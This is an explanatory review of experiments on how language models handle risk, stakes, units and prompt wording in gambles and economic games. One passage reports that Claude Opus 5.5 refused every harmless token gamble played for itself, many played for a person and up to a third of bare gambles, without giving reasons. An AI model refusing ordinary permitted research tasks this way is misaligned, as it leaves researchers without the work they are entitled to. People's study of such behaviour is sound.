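
Even when the odds are clear, a model has to combine them with the amounts at stake. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models single choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes from £0.20 to £12 and no casino, history or target. GPT-4o-mini took the gamble in 53.6% of cases where it had the lower expected value and 56.6% of cases where the two options had equal expected value, so its choices were close to chance in both.

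Newer models did much better. Five of them (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano) chose the worse gamble in 0.2–10.0% of cases and the better one in at least 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the worse gamble in 10.8% of cases, and the older Llama 3.1 70B did so in 21.2%. GPT-4o-mini is the only model that also played Lee and colleagues' slot machine. Since it had trouble with this much easier task, some of its losing bets on the slot machine were probably mistakes. The newer models' results are a reason not to expect the same mistakes from them. However, a single choice is simpler than a long game, in which a model has many chances to continue and must at some point decide to stop.

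Whether a model uses expected value also depends on the question. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The nth toss adds (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. People offer only small amounts, and so did most of the models, with a median of $10 at a temperature of 0.7.

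Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21. At the same temperature, 26 of the 28 models now made offers close to that figure. Most of them offered more for this worse game than for the original, presumably because there was now a finite answer to calculate. These models could calculate an expected value but did not consistently base their offers on it. A slot-machine prompt that asks only whether to bet or stop may also fail to trigger a calculation that the model could do.

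### Free bets with an equal limit

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of stating the answer by the gap between free and fixed betting. In the main experiment, free betting both allowed larger bets and let the model choose them, so either difference could have caused the gap. To separate the two, the researchers tested both rules with the same limits of $10, $30, $50 and $70. The model had to bet the limit every round under the fixed rule, and could bet any amount up to it under the free rule.

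With all five optional lines in the prompt, the free rule led to more bankruptcy at every limit, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average across GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini. At the $70 limit, the three models' rates rose from 0% to 40%, from 2% to 56% and from 20% to 62%. The models went bankrupt more often even though they made smaller bets. Even Gemini, which bet the most, staked an average of $48 when the limit was $70.

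Some of this gap comes from games in which the model never bet. GPT-4o-mini refused the fixed $70 bet in almost two-thirds of games. But Gemini bet in every game at that limit under both rules. It played an average of 5.9 rounds and staked $282 in total with free bets, compared with 2.9 rounds and $188 with fixed bets. When Lee and colleagues counted only bankruptcies within the first $100 staked, the gap narrowed to 26% against 12%.

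A fixed $70 bet also makes the danger obvious, because one loss leaves only $30, while a model that chooses its own bet can always bet small. This probably helps explain why models stop sooner under the fixed rule. It does not explain why LLaMA's bankruptcy rate jumped from 5% to 85% when it could change its bet every round. When LLaMA had to pick one bet size and keep it, it chose about $37 on average. It could usually afford another bet after a loss, and still stopped more often than not. When it could change its bet, it played about 16 rounds at $31 each. Raising the limit from $70 to $100 made no further difference.

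LLaMA's 16 medium-sized bets on a losing machine look more like poor planning, or a habit of continuing, than skilful pursuit of some other goal. Neither a high average balance nor a high target requires betting this way.

### Telling the model that stopping is best

In the most direct control, Lee and colleagues used an extra instruction to tell the models that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping at once maximises expected value, so the models had nothing to calculate. They tested this on five models with a $70 limit and 100 games for each combination. The table gives bankruptcy rates.

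| Model | Fixed bets, without instruction | Fixed bets, with instruction | Free bets, without instruction | Free bets, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12% | 0% | 32% | 2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 7% | 82% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 1% | 15% | 0% |

The average gap in bankruptcy rates between free and fixed betting fell from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. That average includes two GPT models that never went bankrupt even without the instruction, so they could not improve. For the other three models, the gap fell from about 37 points to 14. The same two GPT models went bankrupt in 40% and 56% of free-bet games at this limit when the prompt contained all five optional lines. It is still unknown how the instruction would affect them under a prompt that makes them gamble.

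The instruction nearly eliminated bankruptcies for Gemini and Gemma. The simplest explanation is that these models had not worked out that the game loses money, and stopped once the prompt included that information. But the instruction also names the action that maximises expected value, which hints that this should be the player's goal, and Lee and colleagues elsewhere describe it as an instruction to maximise expected value. A model might also stop just because the prompt recommends stopping. Giving the same recommendation for a clearly profitable machine would show whether models check it against the odds or follow it regardless.

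LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47 of 100 free-bet games. Ignorance is no longer a good explanation for these bankruptcies, unless LLaMA misinterpreted a plain statement. Its small size can't fully explain them either, since Gemma is about as small and never went bankrupt. LLaMA may have treated the statement as true and still bet for the chance of a large win, which would be risk-seeking but not inconsistent. Alternatively, a line of instruction may have little effect compared with a growing record of earlier bets, which makes another bet the natural continuation of the text.

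The bankruptcy rate also overstates or understates how often LLaMA ignored the advice, depending on how that is counted. Suppose a game takes 16 betting rounds to lose, and LLaMA is equally likely to stop at each one. A bankruptcy rate of 47% then means it stopped at only about one decision in twenty. Without the instruction, the same rough calculation gives about one in eighty. But LLaMA might instead have stopped before the first bet in half of the games and never in the rest. The share of games that ended without a bet would show whether the instruction had a small effect on every decision or a complete effect in some games and none in others.

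The experiment varied only the betting rule and the instruction, so it does not show whether telling models that stopping maximises expected value would cancel the effect of a target. A player set on reaching $200 could agree with that advice and still bet. If models with a target kept betting after the advice while models without one stopped, that would be good evidence that the target had changed their aim.

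### Asking for rational answers in other choices

Asking a model to be rational changes its answers much less than telling it the rational answer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from 2022–2024 on sixteen questions that people tend to get wrong, asking each model every question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk or delay, and ten were about beliefs, such as judging a probability.

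Bini and colleagues judge preferences by expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a utility to each possible level of wealth, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Unlike maximising expected value, this allows for risk aversion. In one question, the model first has $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. It then has $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Bini and colleagues count taking the sure option both times as rational. Gambling both times would also be consistent, but they classify that answer as "other".

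Before the questions, the researchers added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as "a rational investor" who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 on the belief questions. Asking the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on the preference questions and had no clear effect on the belief questions. The effects are small, and because there were only six preference questions, they may depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

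The rational-investor line also made models 6.6 points more likely to report high confidence and 11.4 points more likely to describe their reasoning as analytical. Once Bini and colleagues accounted for these two reports, almost none of the line's effect on preference answers remained. They take this as evidence that the line works through confidence and the type of reasoning. But because the reply format puts the choice first and the description of the reasoning last, the description does not show that any analysis came before the choice. A model could choose the sure option and then call its reasoning analytical because that fits both the answer and the role.

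Adding more detailed instructions to the rational-investor line did not improve the answers. On three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for computing expected utility, with the condition that extra money matters less the more one has. In the example above, that condition is enough to favour the sure $1,500 both times. Yet rational answers fell by about 10 points compared with the rational-investor line alone, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. If the models still had to write their choice before working through the steps, the steps would have come too late to guide it.

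Giving models a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information interferes with the models' decisions. Another possible explanation is that the summary spells out typical human answers, and a model may repeat a pattern it has just seen despite a warning at the end. Researchers could test between these explanations by giving models a text of the same length on an unrelated subject.

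Extra information also made the models' forecasts worse in one task. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw a chart of 40 past values and predicted the next ones. Their short-term forecasts were close to rational when the prompt called the series a "stable random process". When the prompt instead gave the form of the equation behind the series, without its key number, the models expected past movements to persist more than they really did. The same extra information did not change people's forecasts.

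These results come from models that are now at least two years old. Among these, the newer and larger models gave fewer rational answers on preferences and more on beliefs. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested did not follow the trend on preferences and tended to choose rationally without being given a special role. Such models make fewer irrational choices to correct, so the small gains of 2022–2024 are weak evidence of what an instruction to be rational would do now.

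## Payoffs named as money, tokens, points or other units

A model that chooses by expected value alone should make the same choice whether a gamble pays in tokens, dollars or litres of water. But choosing differently isn't always a mistake, because the unit can affect how much a payoff is worth.

"Tokens" and "points" are nearly equivalent wordings, since neither unit has any use outside the game. Dollars are different because a second $10 million is less useful to most people than the first, which is a reason to take a safe sum over a gamble. This reason has no obvious counterpart for points. The word "points" may also suggest that the player is in a game and should score as high as possible. A model that gambles for points but plays safe for dollars may therefore be responding to information added by the change of unit, or pursuing a different aim.

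A currency's name can also affect a model's choices when the prompt says the currencies are worth the same. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that they exchange one for one. Half of the prompts added that people prefer Tenits even at a slight loss, for example 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The other half reversed the names. The model then chose between a lottery paying either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount of one currency. The lottery is always worth 10 at the stated exchange rate, so a sure 8 or 5 in either currency is worth less. The models still took the sure amount more often when it came in the popular currency, though less so as the sure amount fell.

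Favouring a popular currency could be sensible, because it may have some advantage that the prompt doesn't mention. In a second experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore told the models only about preferences that don't show which currency people value more. For example, anyone who valued Tenits and Tanas equally would prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. The models again favoured the "popular" currency. But the prompt still said that people "tend to treat them differently", which implies that one of the two is a favourite. The test would be cleaner without that sentence.

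### Dollars against tokens

Mikaelson and colleagues made the most direct comparison between money and an invented unit. They tested nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 50:50 gambles with no story or named player. The gambles had expected values of $4, $20, $100 and $200, with four spreads at each value. The narrowest paid 15% above or below the expected value, and the widest paid double the expected value or nothing. They then repeated the $100 and $200 gambles with tokens in place of dollars.

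To compare gambles of different sizes, they express the certainty equivalent (CE) as a position between the low payoff *L* and the high payoff *H*:

*u* = (CE − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

A risk-neutral model has a *u* of 0.5, and a risk-averse one has a lower *u*. For the gamble between nothing and $400, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a *u* of 0.31, meaning it was as likely to take about $123 for certain as to take the gamble, which was worth $200 on average.

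Of the eight models that gave usable results in dollars, six, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, showed no detectable difference between dollars and tokens. The other two, Llama and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were closer to risk-neutral with tokens. Llama's *u* was about 0.09 higher with tokens, a difference of about 35 tokens on a gamble between 0 and 400. Diminishing value is a weak explanation for this, because a second $200 is about as useful as the first to anyone with ordinary savings. These two models may instead have learned from human writing to associate money with caution. Mikaelson and colleagues chose tokens for their other experiments to avoid such associations.

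On the widest dollar gambles, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, became more cautious as the payoffs grew. Its certainty equivalent fell from 69% of the expected value at $4 to 32% at $200. GLM was about as cautious with 100 or 200 tokens as with the same number of dollars, so its caution at those sizes doesn't depend on the word "dollars". The effect of a payoff's size therefore needs to be separated from the effect of its name.

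Other comparisons between the token and dollar experiments are much less able to isolate the effect of the unit. In the basic token gamble, Claude Sonnet 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. In a separate series of dollar gambles, its certainty equivalent was about 10% below the expected value for a gamble with an expected value of $10. These results don't establish that dollars make Sonnet more cautious, because the gambles and prompts also differ. The token gamble pays 0 or 20, while the dollar gamble pays $5 or $15. The dollar prompt also includes the expected value and an instruction to reason before answering.

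The token experiment also measures caution less precisely than the dollar experiment. Its sure amounts rise by a whole token at a time rather than by 25 cents, so it can easily miss mild caution that the dollar experiment would detect. In the direct comparison, Sonnet treated dollars and tokens alike.

### Who gets the tokens, and what they buy

Mikaelson and colleagues also kept the basic token gamble but changed who would receive the tokens. The model played for itself, for a person it represented, or for another AI model. When it played for someone else, it had to estimate what the recipient would want, so the prompt changed the model's aim.

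Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Their certainty equivalents dropped by 1.8 tokens for Kimi, about 1.1 for GLM and Opus, 0.8 for Llama, and 0.4 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other four models showed no clear difference. People tend to be risk-averse, so the extra caution may simply be a good estimate of what they want. The results varied more when the recipient was an AI. Opus was more cautious with its own tokens than with another model's, while Llama and Kimi were more cautious with the other model's tokens.

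The researchers then gave the tokens a use. When the model played for itself or another AI, the final number of tokens determined either how many extra GPU cores (processors used to run AI models) the recipient would get or how strongly the recipient's later replies would be steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour. When it played for a person, each token was worth $10. The researchers did not try to convince the models that any of this would really happen.

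The table gives approximate certainty equivalents in tokens for four models, with 9.5 again counting as risk-neutral.

| Model | Own tokens, no use | Own tokens, GPU cores | Own tokens, steering | Person's tokens, no use | Person's tokens, $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
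| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

All of the nine models except GPT-5.6 changed their choices in at least one of these comparisons. Across all models, 20 of the 42 usable comparisons showed a statistically reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. In one of the other two, Kimi gambled slightly more for a person when the tokens were worth money.

Eight of nine models responded, but most of the shifts were small. Only two were larger than one token, the gap between neighbouring sure amounts, and both came from Opus when the tokens controlled steering. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B counts among the eight because of a shift of a tenth of a token.

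The effects of the recipient and the money seem to add together. Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by 0.39 tokens when it played for a person and by another 0.67 when that person's tokens were worth dollars. Switching from its own useless tokens to a person's dollars lowered it by 1.06, the sum of the two drops. Every other model with usable data except GPT-5.6 also became more cautious after this switch, with certainty equivalents falling by 0.27 to 1.42 tokens.

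Telling a model what its tokens buy gives it new information, so none of these shifts is a framing effect in the strict sense. The prompts gave no exchange rate for GPU cores or steering, so they did not establish whether 20 tokens would be twice as useful as 10. If the first few cores help most, some caution is reasonable. It is even less clear that twice as much steering is twice as good, which could be why steering led to more caution than GPU cores in all six comparisons where the two clearly differed. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest another reason, that steering changes the model's own behaviour while cores are only a resource.

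For the person's tokens, the prompt gave an explicit exchange rate, and the top prize was only $200. The diminishing value of extra money would barely matter at that size, so the shifts in this case probably reflect what the models have learned about how people treat money.

Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, refused every time when playing for itself, even for tokens with no use, and 69% of the time when playing for a person. It refused less often when that person's tokens were worth money. It also refused up to a third of the bare gambles with no recipient, and it gave no reason for refusing. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main results.

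### From $10 to $10 million

The gambles in the dollar series differ only in size. Each has an even chance of paying 50% more or 50% less than its expected value, which ranges from $10 to $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues tested each gamble against 41 sure amounts, 50 times per amount. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent was below the expected value.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
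|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | close to 0% | within 4% of 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | close to 0% | within 4% of 0% |

All four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. At the highest stakes, Sonnet was indifferent between $7.6 million for certain and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, so it would give up $2.4 million on average to avoid the risk. GPT-5.6 had been risk-neutral in every version of the token gamble but also gave up some expected value here, so its neutrality over 20 tokens does not predict how it would handle a large portfolio.

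This pattern is not necessarily inconsistent. Take a person with $100,000 in savings whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their total wealth, a common textbook assumption about diminishing value. For a gamble of this shape, the certainty equivalent is

CE = √((100,000 + *L*)(100,000 + *H*)) − 100,000

At an expected value of $10, this person is nearly risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent is about 6% below the expected value at $100,000 and about 13% below at $10 million. GPT-5.6's results roughly match this pattern, but Sonnet's don't, because the diminishing value of money can't justify giving up 10% on a $10 gamble. Llama's and Qwen's choices didn't change with the size of the prize. That is more consistent in a narrow sense, but many people would not want a model to handle their life savings that way.

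In a 2002 experiment, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries, then multiplied the payoffs. People became more risk-averse when the larger payoffs were real cash, but their choices changed little when the larger payoffs were hypothetical. Like the people playing for real cash, the four frontier models became more risk-averse as payoffs grew, even though the models' dollars were hypothetical.

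Mikaelson and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models may reproduce what people have written about large sums, or safety training may have taught them to be more cautious when a decision has larger consequences. Either could produce these results. It is also unclear whether the word "dollars" matters here. A series from 10 to 10 million tokens would test that, but the direct comparison between dollars and tokens only goes up to an expected value of 200.

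Llama's response to the stakes also differed between experiments. Its choices did not change with the stakes in this series, but became more cautious as the stakes rose from $4 to $200 in the bare gambles. The prompt in this series gives the expected value, so the model only has to compare two numbers. That may have pushed Llama towards risk neutrality, and running the series without the expected value would test this.

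### Units and amounts in the dictator game

Units can also affect how models share. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models to divide an amount between themselves and another participant in any proportion. They tried eight units, eight amounts and eight system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. Each model answered ten neutral versions of the question ten times. The models were small or are now old, and included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

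Most of the models usually split the amount equally, whatever the unit, whereas people in this game keep about 72% on average. Claude and DeepSeek's V3 model almost always split it equally, but Gemini's answers varied a lot. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin".

These are two names for the same thing, so switching between them changes the meaning as little as a change of unit can. Replacing dollars with litres of water changes more, since a person may need water more than a few dollars. No attitude to fairness would explain why an abbreviation makes a player more generous. However, the result comes from a single pair of names and one older model. Each model also converted its own written answers into numbers, and Einwiller and colleagues discarded refusals and invalid replies, so some of the difference might come from this processing.

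Gemini also gave away a larger share when the amount was larger, while people tend to give a smaller share. Einwiller and colleagues point out that changing the amount also changes the task somewhat. If the first part of the money matters most to a player, one who starts with more can more easily afford to be generous.

Some system prompts also had a strong effect. The long ones used for DeepSeek's chatbot and xAI's Grok made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, but Claude's did not. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. A model's generosity with a given unit may therefore depend on a system prompt written for a different purpose.

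### Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma allows a stricter test than the dollar series, where larger prizes could reasonably change a model's choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with penalties, set in a police interrogation. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. Two copies of the same model play ten rounds and try to keep their total penalties low.

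The researchers multiplied all four penalties by a constant λ, from 0.01 to 1,000. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, defecting in a single round lowers a player's expected penalty by

λ × (2*p* + 4(1 − *p*))

This is positive for every λ, so defecting is still better in a single round, as in the standard game. Over ten rounds, cooperating can still be better if it leads the other player to cooperate later, but multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change that trade-off. For a player who cares only about the total penalty, changing λ is therefore equivalent to changing the units.

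The models did not treat it that way. The first five columns of figures give the models' cooperation rates in English. The last column gives the gap between each model's highest and lowest rates across all ten values of λ, after averaging the rates over five languages.

| Model | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | Gap, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 44% | 42% | 45% | 46% | 8 points |
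| GPT-5.4 Nano | 45% | 86% | 87% | 89% | 76% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94% | 74% | 65% | 64% | 60% | 19 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 47% | 42% | 50% | 37% | 46% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 14% | 88% | 100% | 72% | 100% | 64 points |

All five gaps between the highest and lowest rates were larger than chance would plausibly produce, although some of each gap is random variation in choices, because a gap measured this way can't be negative. Averaging the models would hide much of this, because Gemini cooperated less as the penalties grew while Grok and GPT cooperated more. Most of the models are small, and Grok ran in a version that does not reason before answering. The results may not carry over to reasoning models.

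Han and colleagues point out a flaw in their language comparison. They reused published prompts, and the Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. Differences between languages may therefore come from the stated aim. The flaw does not affect comparisons across λ within a language, since the wording stays the same at every scale. The English prompts state the aim correctly, and four of the five models were most sensitive to λ in English.

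The interrogation story and the line describing the player as cooperative or selfish stayed the same as λ increased the penalties. The effect of that line changed with λ. When no penalty was above 1, Claude cooperated 22 percentage points less often when the player was described as cooperative than when the player was described as selfish. At larger scales, it cooperated 21 points more often with the cooperative description. The story may also matter, because a model that interprets the penalties as years in prison might treat 1,000 and 10,000 as equally bad, although the second is ten times worse under the formula.

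Averaged over all languages, Grok cooperated 88% of the time at λ = 10, 65% at λ = 100 and 87% at λ = 1,000. With 200 games at each scale, a dip that large is very unlikely to be random variation in its choices. It is also hard to explain by any attitude to stakes, because a player who becomes more careful as the penalties grow should not change back when they grow again. Grok's cooperation rate also varied by 76 percentage points in the first round, before either player had seen the other's choices, so the effect starts with the prompt.

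The way the numbers are written may be responsible. Han and colleagues note that amounts below 1 are rarer in text and that models split them into different pieces when processing them. In an earlier study that found a similar oddity with money, *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six older models whether a user should accept a payment for an inconvenience such as a long wait. Some models tended to reject exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting slightly smaller and larger amounts, a pattern that no sensible valuation of time or money would produce. The prompt writes €10 as "10 euros and 0 cents", which may have contributed.

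In Han and colleagues' design, the printed numbers and the size of the penalties always change together. Writing the same amounts in a smaller unit would separate them. For example, changing a fine of 2 dollars to 200 cents multiplies the printed number by 100 without changing the stakes.

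## One gamble reworded dozens of ways, across model generations

Changing a payoff's name or size can give a model a reason to choose differently. Mikaelson and colleagues ran a stricter test, changing only the text around the bet and the way the model had to answer. Every version used the same basic token gamble, where the model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed 5 to 15 tokens. If a model's choices reflect a stable attitude to risk, its certainty equivalent should hardly change.

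### The variants

Four of the changes leave the description of the bet alone. The researchers swapped the order of the options and asked for the answer as multiple choice, free text or JSON (a data format for computer programs). They showed the eleven sure amounts either together in one prompt or in separate prompts, and asked the model either to explain its thinking first or just to answer.

Mikaelson and colleagues also rewrote the prompt, one feature at a time. Some versions give the odds as decimals or put the options in a table. Eighteen change only the tone. The detective-story version begins "The choice was sitting there on the table when you walked in", and the archaic one begins "Behold, a choice is set before thee." The paper counts 37 rewritings, but its printed list has 31, including the original. Most keep the original meaning, but two add the line about maximising tokens, which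 changes the aim of the task.

Each variant in the last group adds one of 30 sentences to the original prompt, such as "Most people choose the certain amount in questions like this" or "My poker group will see your answer." Some are controls with no bearing on the choice, such as "It is a Tuesday." Others could reasonably affect it. For instance, if the tokens determine a model's place on a leaderboard, gambling may be the only way to reach the top. A shift after one of those sentences would be weaker evidence of inconsistency than a shift after the detective-story opening.

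### Fifteen OpenAI models

To look for a trend, the researchers tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. They tested only the first four kinds of change, which were changes to order, format, presentation and requests for reasoning. They used no rewritten prompts or added sentences, so the trend does not directly measure the effect of tone.

Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 typically took a sure 8 tokens over a gamble worth 10 on average, while GPT-5.6 turned down even a sure 9.

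As before, a score of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens. A sure 10 tokens is worth the same as the gamble on average, so a model that gambled at 10 and took a sure 11 would be just as neutral, with a score of about 10.5. Llama 4 Maverick came close to this, scoring 10.44 in the version where it played for itself.

The smaller OpenAI models approached risk neutrality less directly. The mini models' certainty equivalent jumped from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 for GPT-4.1 mini, while the smallest models' fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4 nano. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality. Sensitivity to how the researchers asked the question also fell over the generations, with an unexplained interruption at GPT-5.4 in the two smaller sizes. Within each generation, larger models varied less.

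Not all models from other developers follow this trend. In a separate set of bare dollar gambles, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were more cautious than their predecessors, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4.6. The newer models' choices also depended more on the size and spread of the payoffs.

### Four recent models

Four frontier models also received the rewritten prompts and the added sentences. The table shows how much their answers varied, in tokens. The first column gives the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same prompt, and the other columns give the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents.

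| Model | Same prompt repeated | Rewritten prompts | Added sentences | Option order | Amounts together or apart | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Opus varied most on every measure. The paper's commentary calls it "substantially more stable" than the others, but by the paper's definitions the figures show the opposite. Most of the gaps for Opus are still modest. Changing the answer at just one of the eleven sure amounts moves a model's certainty equivalent by about one token, and only switching between showing the amounts together and showing them separately moved Opus's by more than that. Choice noise probably doesn't explain the gaps, because with 50 answers per sure amount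 it would produce differences of only about 0.2 tokens.

The zeros for rewritten prompts and added sentences are less impressive than they look, because those two columns exclude the 20% of variants that varied most. About six of the added sentences could have changed GPT-5.6's choices without affecting its score. If "Most people choose the certain amount" had a strong effect, it might well have been excluded.

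There is some reason to suspect such sentences, at least in older models. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which favoured a made-up currency after reading that people did, also copied a bias from research abstracts. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them the abstract of one of three reviews on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the review reported a stronger effect in people. However, the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, which is close to telling them to copy the bias. The sentences in the token test come with no such instruction.

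### A stable preference or an easy sum

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they work out the expected value and act on it. The gamble's expected value is half of 20, or 10, whether the prompt is written like a detective novel or a legal contract. A model that compares 10 with the sure amount will give the same answer to both prompts, even if it has no attitude to risk beyond following that rule.

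GPT-4.1's low certainty equivalent may partly reflect trouble comparing the gamble with the sure amounts rather than a dislike of risk. The early OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt showed all the sure amounts or they wrote out their reasoning first, which made the calculation easier. According to experiments cited in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026), people also make mistakes and become cautious when a choice is complex.

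However, showing the amounts together also gives models a midpoint to switch at. The list runs from 5 to 15, so its midpoint is 10, the same as the gamble's expected value. A model that simply switched in the middle would look risk-neutral without calculating anything. In their other experiments, the researchers present each amount separately so that the range cannot serve as a reference point. Repeating the test with a list from 2 to 12 would show whether models switch near the expected value or near the middle.

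The list can't explain the effect of asking for reasoning, and room to do arithmetic may not fully explain it either. Ge and colleagues asked 20 models to choose with no explanation, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a mathematical one. The single sentence brought most models closer to expected value, but the mathematical explanation often helped less. If explanations worked only by giving models room to do arithmetic, the mathematical one should have helped most. However, the experiment did not control whether a model explained itself before or after choosing, and an explanation written afterwards cannot improve the choice.

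Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, from which the model had to estimate the odds. This changed the conversational models' choices much more than the frontier reasoning models' choices. That fits the idea that calculation keeps choices steady, though a list of outcomes also gives less exact information than a stated probability.

Mikaelson and colleagues also examined the reasoning in 13,538 replies in which older and newer models from seven families had chosen the option with the lower expected value, mostly in realistic scenarios. Two other language models classified the reasons given. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and they rarely got it wrong. Arithmetic errors accounted for at most 5% of the choices in every family except GLM, where they accounted for 11%. Several of the older models calculated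 the answer correctly but then chose based on the story in the prompt.

The researchers conclude that newer models have mainly become more likely to follow expected value, rather than learned to calculate it. OpenAI's models fit this conclusion less well than the others. Across all the replies in the analysis, the share that stated an expected value rose from 54% for GPT-4o to 94% for GPT-5.6, the largest increase in any family. More frequent calculation is therefore probably part of the explanation for OpenAI's models, the family behind the fifteen-model trend. A model's written reasoning may also differ from whatever produced its choice, so these percentages don't directly measure how it decides.

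On balance, a habit of calculating explains GPT-5.6's steadiness better than a fixed preference for risk neutrality. The model stayed risk-neutral with 20 tokens at stake, but it became cautious with millions of dollars at stake and was strongly risk-averse in a scenario about a pension fund. A fixed preference should have carried over to those cases. The token gamble also involves very easy arithmetic, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.6 would be equally steady about a 37% chance of 53 tokens.

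### Scenarios with no obvious rule

Thirteen of the study's scenarios give the gamble a realistic setting. In one, the model advises a regional government during a drought. One crop is certain to yield 4 tonnes of grain per hectare, and another has an even chance of yielding 7 tonnes or 1. The prompt does not specify whether to maximize the average harvest or guard against a failed one, and a sensible person could argue for either.

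These settings changed the choices of older models more often than those of their successors. Mikaelson and colleagues compared each model's choices in 21 settings (the thirteen scenarios and eight versions of the token gamble) with its choices in bare gambles of the same shape. The setting made a clear difference in 11 cases for Claude Sonnet 4, 10 for GPT-4o and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For their successors, it made a clear difference in at most one case, the pension fund.

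The pension scenario shows why a calculation may not determine a model's choice. The model manages teachers' retirement savings and chooses between a fund with a guaranteed annual return and one that is equally likely to return 12% or 2% a year for a decade. In two replies to the same version, with a guaranteed return of 5%, Claude Opus 5 calculated that a moderately risk-averse investor would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed return of about 6.9% a year. It chose the safe fund in one reply, citing its duty to the teachers, and the gamble in the other.

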